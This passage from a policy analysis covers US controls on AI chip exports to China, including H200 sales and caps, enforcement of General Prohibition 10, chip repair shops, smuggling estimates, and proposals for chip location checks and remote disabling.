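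Chinese restrictions were the main obstacle to sales. In January, Chinese customs told its agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to Reuters. In July, *The Information* reported that officials would now let companies buy a limited number of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese chips. Regulators also let companies ship H200s to Hong Kong, which has its own customs regime. Hong Kong can't power the chips, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

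### How much a shipment adds

Judging these numbers requires an estimate of how much AI computing power China already has. Epoch AI's count gave China about 5% of the world's total, and ChinaTalk's broader count gave it about an eighth. Converting those shares into H100-equivalents requires a figure for the world total, which can be roughly estimated in three steps.

1. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025. If a 910C is worth 60% of an H100 and a 910B half as much as a 910C, that is about 440,000 H100-equivalents.
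2. American firms were on course to produce at least twenty times as much as Chinese ones that year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That makes about 8.8 million, and 9.2 million for both countries together.
3. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so the year's production was two-thirds of the total at the end of it. The total was therefore about 14 million.

Five per cent of 14 million is 700,000, and an eighth is 1.75 million. The lower figure is probably too low, because Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 come to about 590,000 by the same conversion, which would leave only about 110,000 for the Nvidia chips that China had been buying for years. One million seems a reasonable middle value. About 400,000 of that would come from chips other than Huawei's Ascends, presumably mostly Nvidia's. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

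| H200 chips | Number | Share of a stock of 700,000 | Share of 1 million | Share of 1.75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | 89,000 | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| China's reported import limit | 200,000 | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| Reportedly held in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Allowed by the US volume limit | 850,000 | 121% | 85% | 49% |

IAPS gives a much higher estimate, that 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline equivalent to at most 356,000 H200s, which is less than Huawei had shipped in the two previous years but close to estimates of what China would produce in 2026. The baseline therefore seems to include only one year's new supply, not all the chips already installed.

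Peak speed also doesn't account for memory, the part of the chip that China finds hardest to make. An H200 carries six stacks of HBM3E, a newer generation than the memory Chinese firms stockpiled in 2024. The full 850,000 chips would bring China 5.1 million stacks, two and a half times what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. BIS forbids Samsung to sell HBM3E separately to China, but under an H200 licence China can buy it already installed in the chip.

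### Do sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues that each chip it sells in China takes a customer from Huawei, along with revenue that would have paid for Huawei's next design. It adds that sales keep Chinese programmers writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and that the more they write, the harder it is for them to switch. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia when it negotiated the H200 deal, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Kessler made a similar argument when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that the controls themselves have led China to speed up its push for self-sufficiency.

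Opponents answer that China can't replace the H200 soon whatever Nvidia does. Huawei does not plan a chip to match it until the last quarter of 2027, and IFP expects China's total output to be only 1–2% of America's in 2026. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories could meanwhile use imported H200s to build supercomputers close to the best American ones, though training would cost about 50% more. According to *Washington weighs 75,000 chip cap as H200 saga twists again* (2026), analysts at CNAS found that the volume permitted under the rule was nearly equal to OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025.

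The two sides disagree most directly about displacement, meaning whether an imported H200 replaces an Ascend or adds to China's total supply. In 2026 imports mostly added to supply. Huawei lacked the memory to make enough chips for its existing customers, so when one of them bought from Nvidia, an Ascend became available to someone else. Imports could hurt Huawei's revenue only if there were enough of them to leave it with unsold chips. Nvidia's argument is therefore stronger for a later year such as 2028 than for 2026, and it depends on sales large enough to first give China a great deal of computing power.

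Chinese companies have remained attached to Nvidia, much as Nvidia predicted. Demand was strong enough that the asking price of an eight-chip H200 server tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

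But the Chinese government decides how many chips Chinese companies may import, and it has acted to prevent the dependence that Nvidia hoped its sales would create. It let in H200s for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved the running of models for domestic suppliers. Officials evidently agree with Nvidia that unlimited imports would hurt Huawei, so they did not allow them. By January, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had acknowledged that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Karson Elmgren of IAPS, quoted by Prior, takes the refusal as a sign that China is confident it can replace American chips in the medium term.

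The opponents were right that sales would not stop China from replacing foreign chips with domestic ones, but their warnings about the volume of sales have not come true. Based on the sales figure, China bought about a tenth of what the rule allowed. But that depended on Chinese policy, which could change within a week. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong exist, they are a stockpile close to the mainland that American licences helped to build.

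### The AI Overwatch Act

In response, House Republicans included the AI Overwatch Act in the text of the annual defence bill in December 2026. Its main provision would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips (Blackwell is Nvidia's generation after the H200) to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Other advanced chips, including the H200, would still be licensed case by case, but Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. The act would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to advanced chips, according to *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (CFi.CN, 2026).

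The Act would write into law the current limit on which chips China can legally add to its stockpile. Nvidia cannot sell Blackwells to China today, but a president can allow those sales in a trade deal, as happened with the H20 and the H200. Under the Act, that change would require a vote of Congress, which is also the Act's main drawback for an administration that uses chip sales as a bargaining tool.

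The ban would not stop China from building large systems out of H200s. IFP points out that Nvidia's marketing claim that Blackwell runs models thirty times faster than the H200 compares Blackwell at its best with the older chip at its worst. A buyer with enough money and electricity can make up part of the difference by using more H200s. The ban's effect therefore depends a good deal on how strictly BIS and Congress treat H200 licences, which the Act leaves to them.

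If the president signs the bill in December, the 18 months will end in June 2028. Huawei plans to match the H200 about six months before that, and by then Blackwell will be an older product. Nvidia could then argue for selling Blackwell on the same grounds it used for the H200.

### Caps instead of bans

A quantity cap could offer some of the benefits of both policies, because Nvidia would keep some revenue and contact with Chinese developers while the stockpile would grow by a known amount. A cap is also among the easier controls to enforce, since one company makes nearly all the chips and each shipment passes through an American laboratory, but it is difficult to decide how many chips to allow.

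BIS tied its cap to past American purchases, which are unrelated to how many chips China has. Suppose that China starts with a million H100-equivalents, loses 10% of them in a year and makes 350,000 itself. Estimates of its 2026 output range from about 250,000, implied by IFP (2026), to 390,000, the CNAS average quoted in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. In this example, five American companies start with 9.8 million, about 70% of the assumed 14 million, and double their holdings during the year.

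| Licensed sales in the year | China's stock after one year | As a share of the five companies' 19.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 million | 6.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.35 million | 6.9% |
| 850,000 | 2.10 million | 10.7% |

China's stock begins the year at about 10% of the American companies' stock. Sales up to the full cap would have kept it at about 10%, offsetting a year of American growth. A cap of 100,000 would offset very little of that growth by comparison.

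Officials in Washington also considered a limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese buyer, with AMD's chip counted towards it. This would have restrained the largest firms, but total exports could still have approached a million, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Weighs 75,000-Unit Cap on China AI Chips*. A per-buyer limit needs a national limit as well, because just 13 or 14 buyers at 75,000 chips each would bring the total to about a million, and a company that reaches its limit can rent chips from one that hasn't.

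A cap on one product also doesn't limit sales of the others. Since October 2023, a TPP of 4,800 has been enough by itself to bring a chip under US controls. If the RTX Pro 5500 stays below that, each card has at most 30% of an H100's TPP, and 3 million of them could add up to 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole H200 allowance. The real figure may be much lower, and the 3 million cards are orders, not deliveries. But a cap meant to control the size of the stock has to count every chip, and it should count memory as well as processing power.

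A tighter cap of 100,000 chips would have reduced Nvidia's revenue by almost nothing in 2026, since it appears to have sold only 89,000. The cap would start to limit sales if the Chinese government opened the market. It could not hold back any chips already in Hong Kong by then, because a cap on exports applies only to chips that have not yet been exported.

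## Bans on using, repairing and supporting items already delivered

General Prohibition 10, the US rule against using or servicing illegally exported items, can apply to chips that have already been delivered. In May 2025 BIS warned companies around the world that the rule probably covered Huawei's Ascend processors. The rule gives many foreign companies a good reason to avoid those chips, but BIS can do little to a company that uses them inside China.

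### How General Prohibition 10 works

An offence under General Prohibition 10 has four elements:

1. The item falls under the Export Administration Regulations, the rulebook that BIS enforces. The rulebook covers American goods anywhere in the world and, through the foreign direct product rule, many goods made abroad with American technology.
2. Someone has broken the regulations in connection with the item, or is about to. For example, a smuggler took a chip to China without a licence.
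3. The person dealing with the item knows about the violation. Being aware of a "high probability" counts as knowledge.
4. That person then buys, sells, finances, stores, uses, lends, transports or services the item, or does one of several other listed acts.

The prohibition applies only when there is a violation, so it does not cover goods that a buyer imported legally before a control took effect. Such goods make up a large part of a typical stockpile, and include any memory Chinese firms bought legally in the rush of December 2024.

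For years BIS applied the prohibition mainly to companies that had reported their own violations and had to leave the goods alone until BIS gave them a waiver. According to Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, this changed in 2022, when BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of the controls. A company that serviced a listed aircraft could then no longer claim not to know about the apparent breach. Lichtenbaum, a former Commerce Department official, compares the list to an is-informed letter addressed to a whole industry.

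### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS used the same method against Chinese AI chips on 13 May 2025. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and extends the presumption of a violation to any chip above the US performance limits from a company headquartered in China. BIS reasoned that such a chip was probably designed with American software or made on machines that rely on American technology. In that case, the designer needed a licence to send its files to the foundry, and the foundry needed one to deliver the finished chips. Any deal involving certain companies on the Entity List also needed a licence.

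The guidance tells anyone who plans to use such a chip to confirm with the supplier that these licences exist. It exempts only people who obtain a chip solely to test what it can do. The presumption is well founded for Ascends with Taiwanese dies, because Huawei obtained those dies by deception.

The Commerce Department first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The Japan Times reported that about a week later the department had dropped that phrase and was warning only of "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs", meaning Chinese AI chips. But the guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad", so the change softened the wording of the announcement more than the legal position.

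China still objected to the softer wording. On 21 May its commerce ministry said that anyone who implemented or helped implement the American measure might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and "must bear the corresponding legal responsibility" (Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* gives the text). The dispute also threatened the trade-war truce that the two governments had reached earlier that month, according to Fortune (2025).

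China has since shown it is willing to act on such threats. In May 2026, in a case concerning five oil refineries, it issued its first order forbidding compliance with a foreign sanction. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies as well as Chinese firms, and it lets injured Chinese parties sue for damages. A similar order on Ascend chips would force a multinational's Chinese subsidiary to break either Chinese law or the law of the country restricting the chips.

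BIS has fewer visible results from its own threat over the use of Ascend chips. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to a House committee, Kessler (2026) listed the agency's landmark cases of the past year. They concerned chipmaking machines, design software, car electronics and smuggled servers, and none was about the use of an Ascend chip.

### Who has reason to comply

BIS can fine a foreign company, cut it off from American goods and technology, and refer its staff for prosecution. A bank in Singapore or a cloud company in Malaysia has a lot to lose from any of these, and can usually buy Nvidia chips instead. Lichtenbaum thinks the guidance is meant to make such companies choose Nvidia. It can do that without leading to many prosecutions.

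Huawei and SMIC are already on the Entity List, so they have less to lose from violating a ban. A Chinese company that operates only at home can ignore an American fine, and American prosecutors cannot have its managers arrested unless they travel abroad. It also risks punishment at home if it complies. Large companies such as ByteDance and Tencent are more exposed because they have foreign business and want American licences for Nvidia chips. But they also depend on the goodwill of the Chinese government, which wants them to use domestic chips. Huawei said in the autumn of 2026 that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, which suggests the guidance did little to reduce demand there.

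Deterring foreign buyers doesn't shrink China's stock either. Huawei was short of processors in 2026, so any Ascend chip that a foreign customer turned down could be sold to a Chinese one instead. The guidance may help Nvidia keep its foreign markets, but it probably leaves slightly more computing power in China.

A broader reading of the prohibition could affect the chips that stay in China. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have told industry groups that a company would risk penalties if it exported any part that a third party then built into a server with an Ascend chip. They also said that updating software on such a server would count as servicing the chip if the software supports the chip's use. On this reading, American and allied firms would have to stop supplying parts and software to much of the Chinese AI industry. These firms would take the threat of penalties seriously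 because they do business in the West.

Lichtenbaum doubts that the text supports this. A company that supplies a network card, for example, does nothing to the Ascend itself, and the card is not the item that was exported illegally. BIS could avoid the dispute by writing an ordinary licence requirement for parts and software meant for Ascend servers. Suppliers would then know which sales to refuse, but those in allied countries would lose business and face Chinese retaliation over a rule their own governments did not make.

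BIS has been lenient with data centres that use American chips, even outside China, where it has much more power. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, published on 31 May 2026, confirmed that companies with Chinese parents need a licence for advanced chips wherever the companies are located. It added that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules need not stop using or servicing such chips because of the guidance. Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, interprets this as covering chips that arrived without a valid licence.

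BIS had a fair reason to be lenient. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* points out that BIS had confused the industry a year earlier by announcing that it would not enforce parts of another rule. Still, BIS chose to let owners keep using these chips when it could have pressed them to stop.

### Repairing banned Nvidia chips in China

Nearly every Nvidia H100 in China arrived in breach of the controls, because the United States banned the chip's sale there before it was launched. General Prohibition 10 lists "servicing" among the acts it prohibits. But Chinese law permits the repair of these chips, and a small industry repairs them and advertises on social media.

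*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a July Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, found around a dozen companies in China repairing these chips. One firm in Shenzhen had a test room with space for 256 servers and was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. Another could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price. Both worked mostly on H100s and the older A100s. Some of the A100s were probably imported legally, since Nvidia had sold that chip for more than two years before the ban.

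The shops test software, repair fans, find faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. Reuters did not say where the parts come from. One likely source is chips that are beyond repair, which a ban on exporting parts would not affect.

Nvidia is not allowed to repair or replace restricted chips in China. Elsewhere, it usually replaces defective chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the growth of the repair trade is evidence against that.

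The lack of official service costs Chinese owners fairly little. Industry sources told Reuters that a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If a fifth of an owner's chips need repair each year, at $2,800 apiece, the average cost is $560 per chip per year, about 2% of the $27,000 price of a new H200. At $2,800 each, repairs make sense even if they often fail.

### What withholding repair does to the loss rate

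The effect on the stock depends on how many chips develop faults and how many of those the shops can fix. Let f be the share of chips that need repair in a year and r the share of those that return to work. The yearly loss rate is then

d = f × (1 − r)

With an official warranty, d would be close to zero for the first three years because Nvidia would replace nearly every failed chip.

Published figures for f vary widely, partly because they count different things. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a cluster of 3,000 GPUs runs for at most 56.6 hours on average between failures. That makes about 155 failures a year, or one for every 19 chips, so f would be about 5% if each failure sent a different chip for repair. The same paper reports that a Meta training run on 992 A100s restarted more than 105 times in 60 days, a pace of about 64 restarts a year for every 100 chips. Many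 interruptions end with a reboot, so they are a poor guide to how much hardware breaks.

Permanent chip failures are a better measure, but the detailed evidence on them is old. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a study of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average, from which *GATE* derives an annual loss of about 30%. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, so some of the early losses probably came from a weak batch. The two to five years that Reuters reported corresponds to an f of 20% to 50%. According to its industry sources, a chip's lifespan depends on how heavily it is used and how often it is maintained.

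The table shows the loss rate for three values of f and how many chips out of an illustrative million would still work after three years with no new supply.

| Chips needing repair each year | No repair | Half repaired | 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% lost a year; 857,000 left | 2.5%; 927,000 | 1%; 970,000 |
| 20% | 20%; 512,000 | 10%; 729,000 | 4%; 885,000 |
| 30% | 30%; 343,000 | 15%; 614,000 | 6%; 831,000 |

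Nobody has published the shops' success rate, but their capacity limits r. The two firms that spoke to Reuters could repair 700 chips a month between them. If all twelve shops averaged 350, they could handle about 50,000 a year. If China has 400,000 banned Nvidia chips and a fifth need repair each year, the shops could fix at most 63% of the 80,000 faulty chips, and d would be at least 7.5%. If f were 5%, they would have capacity to spare. These numbers date from mid-2025, and the trade was growing.

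Withholding official repair therefore seems likely to add one to ten percentage points to the yearly loss. On 400,000 chips, even ten points would mean only 40,000 more chips lost each year. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 were about 89,000 chips, enough to replace that loss twice over.

Faulty chips also sit idle while they wait for repair. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research system, and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than their work requires. Every operator needs spares, but a Chinese one has to find them on the black market or send its faulty chips to Shenzhen for repair. If a repair takes a month and a fifth of the chips need one each year, about 1.7% of the stock is under repair at any time.

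The US government could try to close repair shops by adding them to the Entity List or threatening their owners with prosecution. BIS can fine an offender about $374,000 for a single repair, even when the transaction was worth much less. But a small firm in Shenzhen that has no American customers and buys nothing directly from abroad has no reason to pay.

### The case against Applied Materials

Suppliers with headquarters in the United States are much easier to punish. Applied Materials paid a $252 million penalty in February 2026 over shipments of ion implanters, machines that shoot charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company sent the main equipment for 54 of them to SMIC through South Korea in 2021 and 2022 without a licence, and tried to send equipment for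 two more.

Before the restrictions, Applied shipped the equipment directly to SMIC from its plant in Massachusetts. In September 2020 BIS told the company in an is-informed letter that it needed a licence. The next day a manager wrote that a plan to finish the machines in South Korea had to go into "hyper drive". Applied then built part of each machine in Massachusetts and sent it to Korea, along with nearly all the remaining parts, for final assembly and testing. Its trade staff believed this "substantial transformation" made the machines Korean. BIS replied that the phrase comes from customs law and is not in the export rules.

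The order also quotes Applied's commercial reasons. The company feared that losing SMIC altogether would cost it more than $1 billion a year, and one manager warned that competitors were "knocking on their door". The $252 million fine equals about three months of the business it was trying to protect. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban, which is suspended as long as Applied pays on time and completes two audits of its sales to China. Applied made about 90% of its revenue abroad, so the ban is a far more serious threat than the fine.

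The penalty came more than three and a half years after the last completed shipment, when the machines were already in China. SMIC had called the implanters the bottleneck in the expansion of its Beijing subsidiary. General Prohibition 10 now applies to anyone who services the 54 machines, because a public order identifies them as illegal exports. It does not apply to the 180 tools that Applied sold SMIC between 2016 and 2020, most of which needed no licence. Many of those tools still work, and stopping support for them requires a separate rule on servicing.

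Fining suppliers works mainly by discouraging the next sale. If a seller earns a margin m on an illegal sale and has a chance p of being fined twice the sale's value, the sale is profitable on average when p is less than m/2. At an illustrative margin of 40%, BIS would have to catch and fully punish more than one illegal sale in five to make such sales unprofitable, and a larger share if a sale also helps the seller keep a valuable customer.

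Peters (2026), the head of enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the current maximum penalty was too low to deter violations. That maximum is twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. He contrasted it with the maximum of about $1.2 million per illegal transaction under the law on arms exports. But twice the value already exceeds $1.2 million for any sale above $600,000, so replacing the $374,000 figure with $1.2 million would raise the maximum only for smaller sales. To raise it for machines that cost millions of dollars each, Congress would have to increase the multiple.

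### BIS's staff, budget and overseas checks

Raising p requires investigators. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that BIS grew from 403 funded posts in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term plan for how many it needed. According to BIS's budget request for 2026, each enforcement agent was handling an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies (BIS (2025)).

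For the 2027 fiscal year, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its posts from 299 to 669. If the number of agents grew in proportion and the caseload stayed the same, each agent would have about 12 cases. Kessler told the House committee that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", which is much more than his own request would provide. The request also included $11.7 million for 38 posts to add engineers and other specialists who can judge whether an item needed a licence.

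Congress has been willing to provide most of the money, but slowly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the request for all of BIS at $450 million and doubts that even this would close the gap. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. But in December 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed only temporary funding until 19 March 2027, with no full-year budget for the Commerce Department. Temporary funding normally keeps agencies near the previous year's level, so large-scale hiring would have to wait until at least spring.

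BIS also wants more officers abroad to check whether buyers are using goods as promised. It had 12 in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and 25 a year later. It has asked for 65. In the 2023 fiscal year BIS carried out a record 1,500 checks worldwide, according to WTTL's *Eztevez Asks Hill for Funds to Meet Workload*. That is few for all controlled goods in all countries, and a visit can mislead inspectors. In a case American prosecutors brought in 2026, smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers while the real servers were in China.

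More officers would be most useful in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where they could catch diverted chips before they reach China. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting even licensed buyers inside China. A larger budget would not give its officers access to a Huawei data centre. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the checking, which would let it cover more sites without hiring as many officers. Exporters could pay for the audits as a condition of their licences, but this would not cover chips exported without a licence.

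## Locating chips abroad and limiting who may rent them

Chinese companies also rent American chips in foreign data centres over the internet, or have intermediaries buy them abroad and ship them to China. Both methods depend on firms in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and those firms have far more to lose from American penalties than a repair shop in Shenzhen does.

China probably gets a large amount of computing power from smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's count of the country's computing power, which includes these chips, is about a million H100-equivalents higher than Epoch AI's, which excludes them. That gap is larger than the whole US allowance for the H200, but it is a rough guide at best because the two counts also differ in method.

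### How many chips are smuggled

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in the previous year, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia processors reached China in three months of 2025. At $27,000 each, that is 37,000 chips a quarter, or about 150,000 a year. The newest chips cost more on the black market, so the true number of chips may be lower.

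A single intermediary can account for a large share of diverted chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, enough for about 440,000 chips at $27,000 each, and reports that some may have gone to China.

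Researchers have also tried to count chips by looking for them in use. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining chips, about 3.4 million, belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners and could easily include a few hundred thousand smuggled chips. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

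Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The main sign is cooling equipment, and smaller sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. A smuggler who spread 140,000 chips over a hundred sites would therefore have a good chance of hiding all of them from satellites.

### Paper records, inspections and recalls

Most checks start with export records. An auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each one through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts to the data centre meant to receive it. The trail is often hard to follow after the first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and then many small resellers. Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it knows the reseller intends to divert the chips, although it isn't allowed to ignore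 warning signs. Avellar and Grunewald rate paper checks as the least effective way of locating chips, because documents are easy to forge.

On-site inspection is better, but the dummy servers in the 2026 smuggling case showed that inspectors can't rely on serial-number stickers. One defendant in that case also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Inspectors can instead switch a server on and have the chip prove its identity with its secret key, which a replica can't do. Video inspections cost less, but the site's staff control what the camera shows, and software can now generate a convincing fake feed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor give unexpected instructions during the call, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

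They also propose random recalls. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chip is already in China would struggle to get it back in time.

A fairly small sample is enough to catch large-scale diversion. Suppose a company has secretly moved a tenth of its 2,000 chips to China. Each recall has a 90% chance of picking a chip that is still there, so the chance that n recalls all miss is about 0.9ⁿ. With 29 recalls, the chance of catching the company is about 95%. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little work because data centre operators already replace faulty chips. But the study they cite found a replacement rate of only 0.45% a year, or nine chips in 2,000, so 29 recalls would more than triple the number of chips that staff remove, though this would still be a small job for a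 company with 2,000 chips.

### Measuring location by signal delay

A chip can also help show where it is without being removed from its rack. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark times the round trip. The chip can't prepare its answer in advance because the number is different each time, and a machine closer to the landmark can't answer in its place without the key.

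Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds on each leg, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the landmark. In general,

maximum distance = 200 km × (round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A chip tends to look farther away than it is because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment delays traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. A chip 300 km away may easily take 10 milliseconds to answer. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close, but a slow one may only reflect these delays.

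To make a chip seem closer than it is, a smuggler needs a faster connection than the landmark's operator expects. Suppose the operator takes a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is within 500 km, because ordinary internet traffic covers only half the theoretical distance. A smuggler with a straight private fibre could return an answer from 900 km away in 9 milliseconds, and the chip would seem to be within 450 km. The operator can prevent this by assuming the full fibre speed of 200 km per millisecond. Radio links are faster, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious operator would allow for 1,500 km instead of 1,000 km for a 10-millisecond round trip.

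For each of five possible landmarks, the table gives the approximate distance to the nearest part of mainland China, excluding small islands, and the shortest possible response time from a chip there.

| Landmark | Distance to mainland China | Quickest round trip by fibre | Quickest round trip by radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 30 km | 0.3 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
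| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Abu Dhabi | 2,400 km | 24 ms | 16 ms |
| Jakarta | 2,700 km | 27 ms | 18 ms |

For a data centre in Singapore or southern Malaysia, a limit of 10 milliseconds excludes China and leaves plenty of time for ordinary delays. In Bangkok, the limit would have to be about 5 milliseconds. The method can't distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, so it couldn't show whether the H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong had crossed the border.

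A location check can't find chips that are still in boxes, because a chip has to be installed and online to respond. The check therefore misses diversion during shipping and storage. A smuggler can also keep installed chips off the internet. BIS would then have to treat a missing response as a warning sign, which would require a register of where each chip is supposed to be. Someone who takes over a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

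Locating chips would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald put the chip software at under $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure would buy about 460 H200s. Engineers have built a basic version of the software for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. Nvidia has described its software as opt-in, so customers who want to hide where their chips are can decline it.

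### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. As introduced in May 2025, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before export. Licence holders would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill requires only that the techniques be "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, so signal delay is one option among several.

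The requirement would apply mainly to new chips. The 2025 text also covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it could apply to an older chip if its owner resold it. A chip that stays in the same data centre would not be covered.

Nvidia could go further than the bill does by adding location checks to many existing chips with a software update, since chips such as the H100 already contain the necessary keys. Owners in Malaysia or the Gulf might accept the update to keep their warranties or to qualify for new chips. An owner of smuggled chips in China would have no reason to install it. The act would therefore make it harder to add to China's stock through third countries, but it would have almost no effect on the chips already there.

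### Remote disabling

A location check gives BIS information, but someone still has to act on it. Remote disabling, or a kill switch, would let someone outside the data centre stop the chip, either by sending it a command or by giving it a licence that expires unless the owner keeps renewing it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a register of chip locations, but only four included kill switches.

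Disabling chips would let governments raise the yearly loss rate of finished chips, which they cannot do now. Expiring licences would be especially effective, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if it were kept offline. But this works only for chips designed with the feature, so the H100s and Ascends in China today would keep running.

Nvidia strongly opposes the idea. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control and an opening for hackers. A criminal or hostile state with a stolen key could shut down computers in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. Nvidia also fears losing sales, because foreign customers may not want a data centre that Washington can turn off.

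China's government has objected to both location tracking and remote disabling. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that the company could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied those claims.

Supporters of location checks reply that the check only needs the chip to sign a number, which does not let anyone stop the chip or read its owner's data. This answers the security objection well, particularly if outsiders can inspect the software. It is less likely to satisfy the Chinese government, which has its own reasons to discourage Nvidia purchases. But the chips that BIS most wants to track are in third countries, where China has no say over what a data centre installs.

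The objections to disabling chips are harder to answer. A well-designed licence system could limit the damage from a stolen key, but its purpose is to give a foreign government power over the owner's computers. Host countries would have good reason to refuse, and some would buy Chinese chips instead once Huawei had any to spare. Banning sales of new chips to data centres that break the rules gives Washington much of the same leverage without creating a key that others could steal.

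### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, American controls covered the shipment of chips but not their rental. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to it in Beijing.

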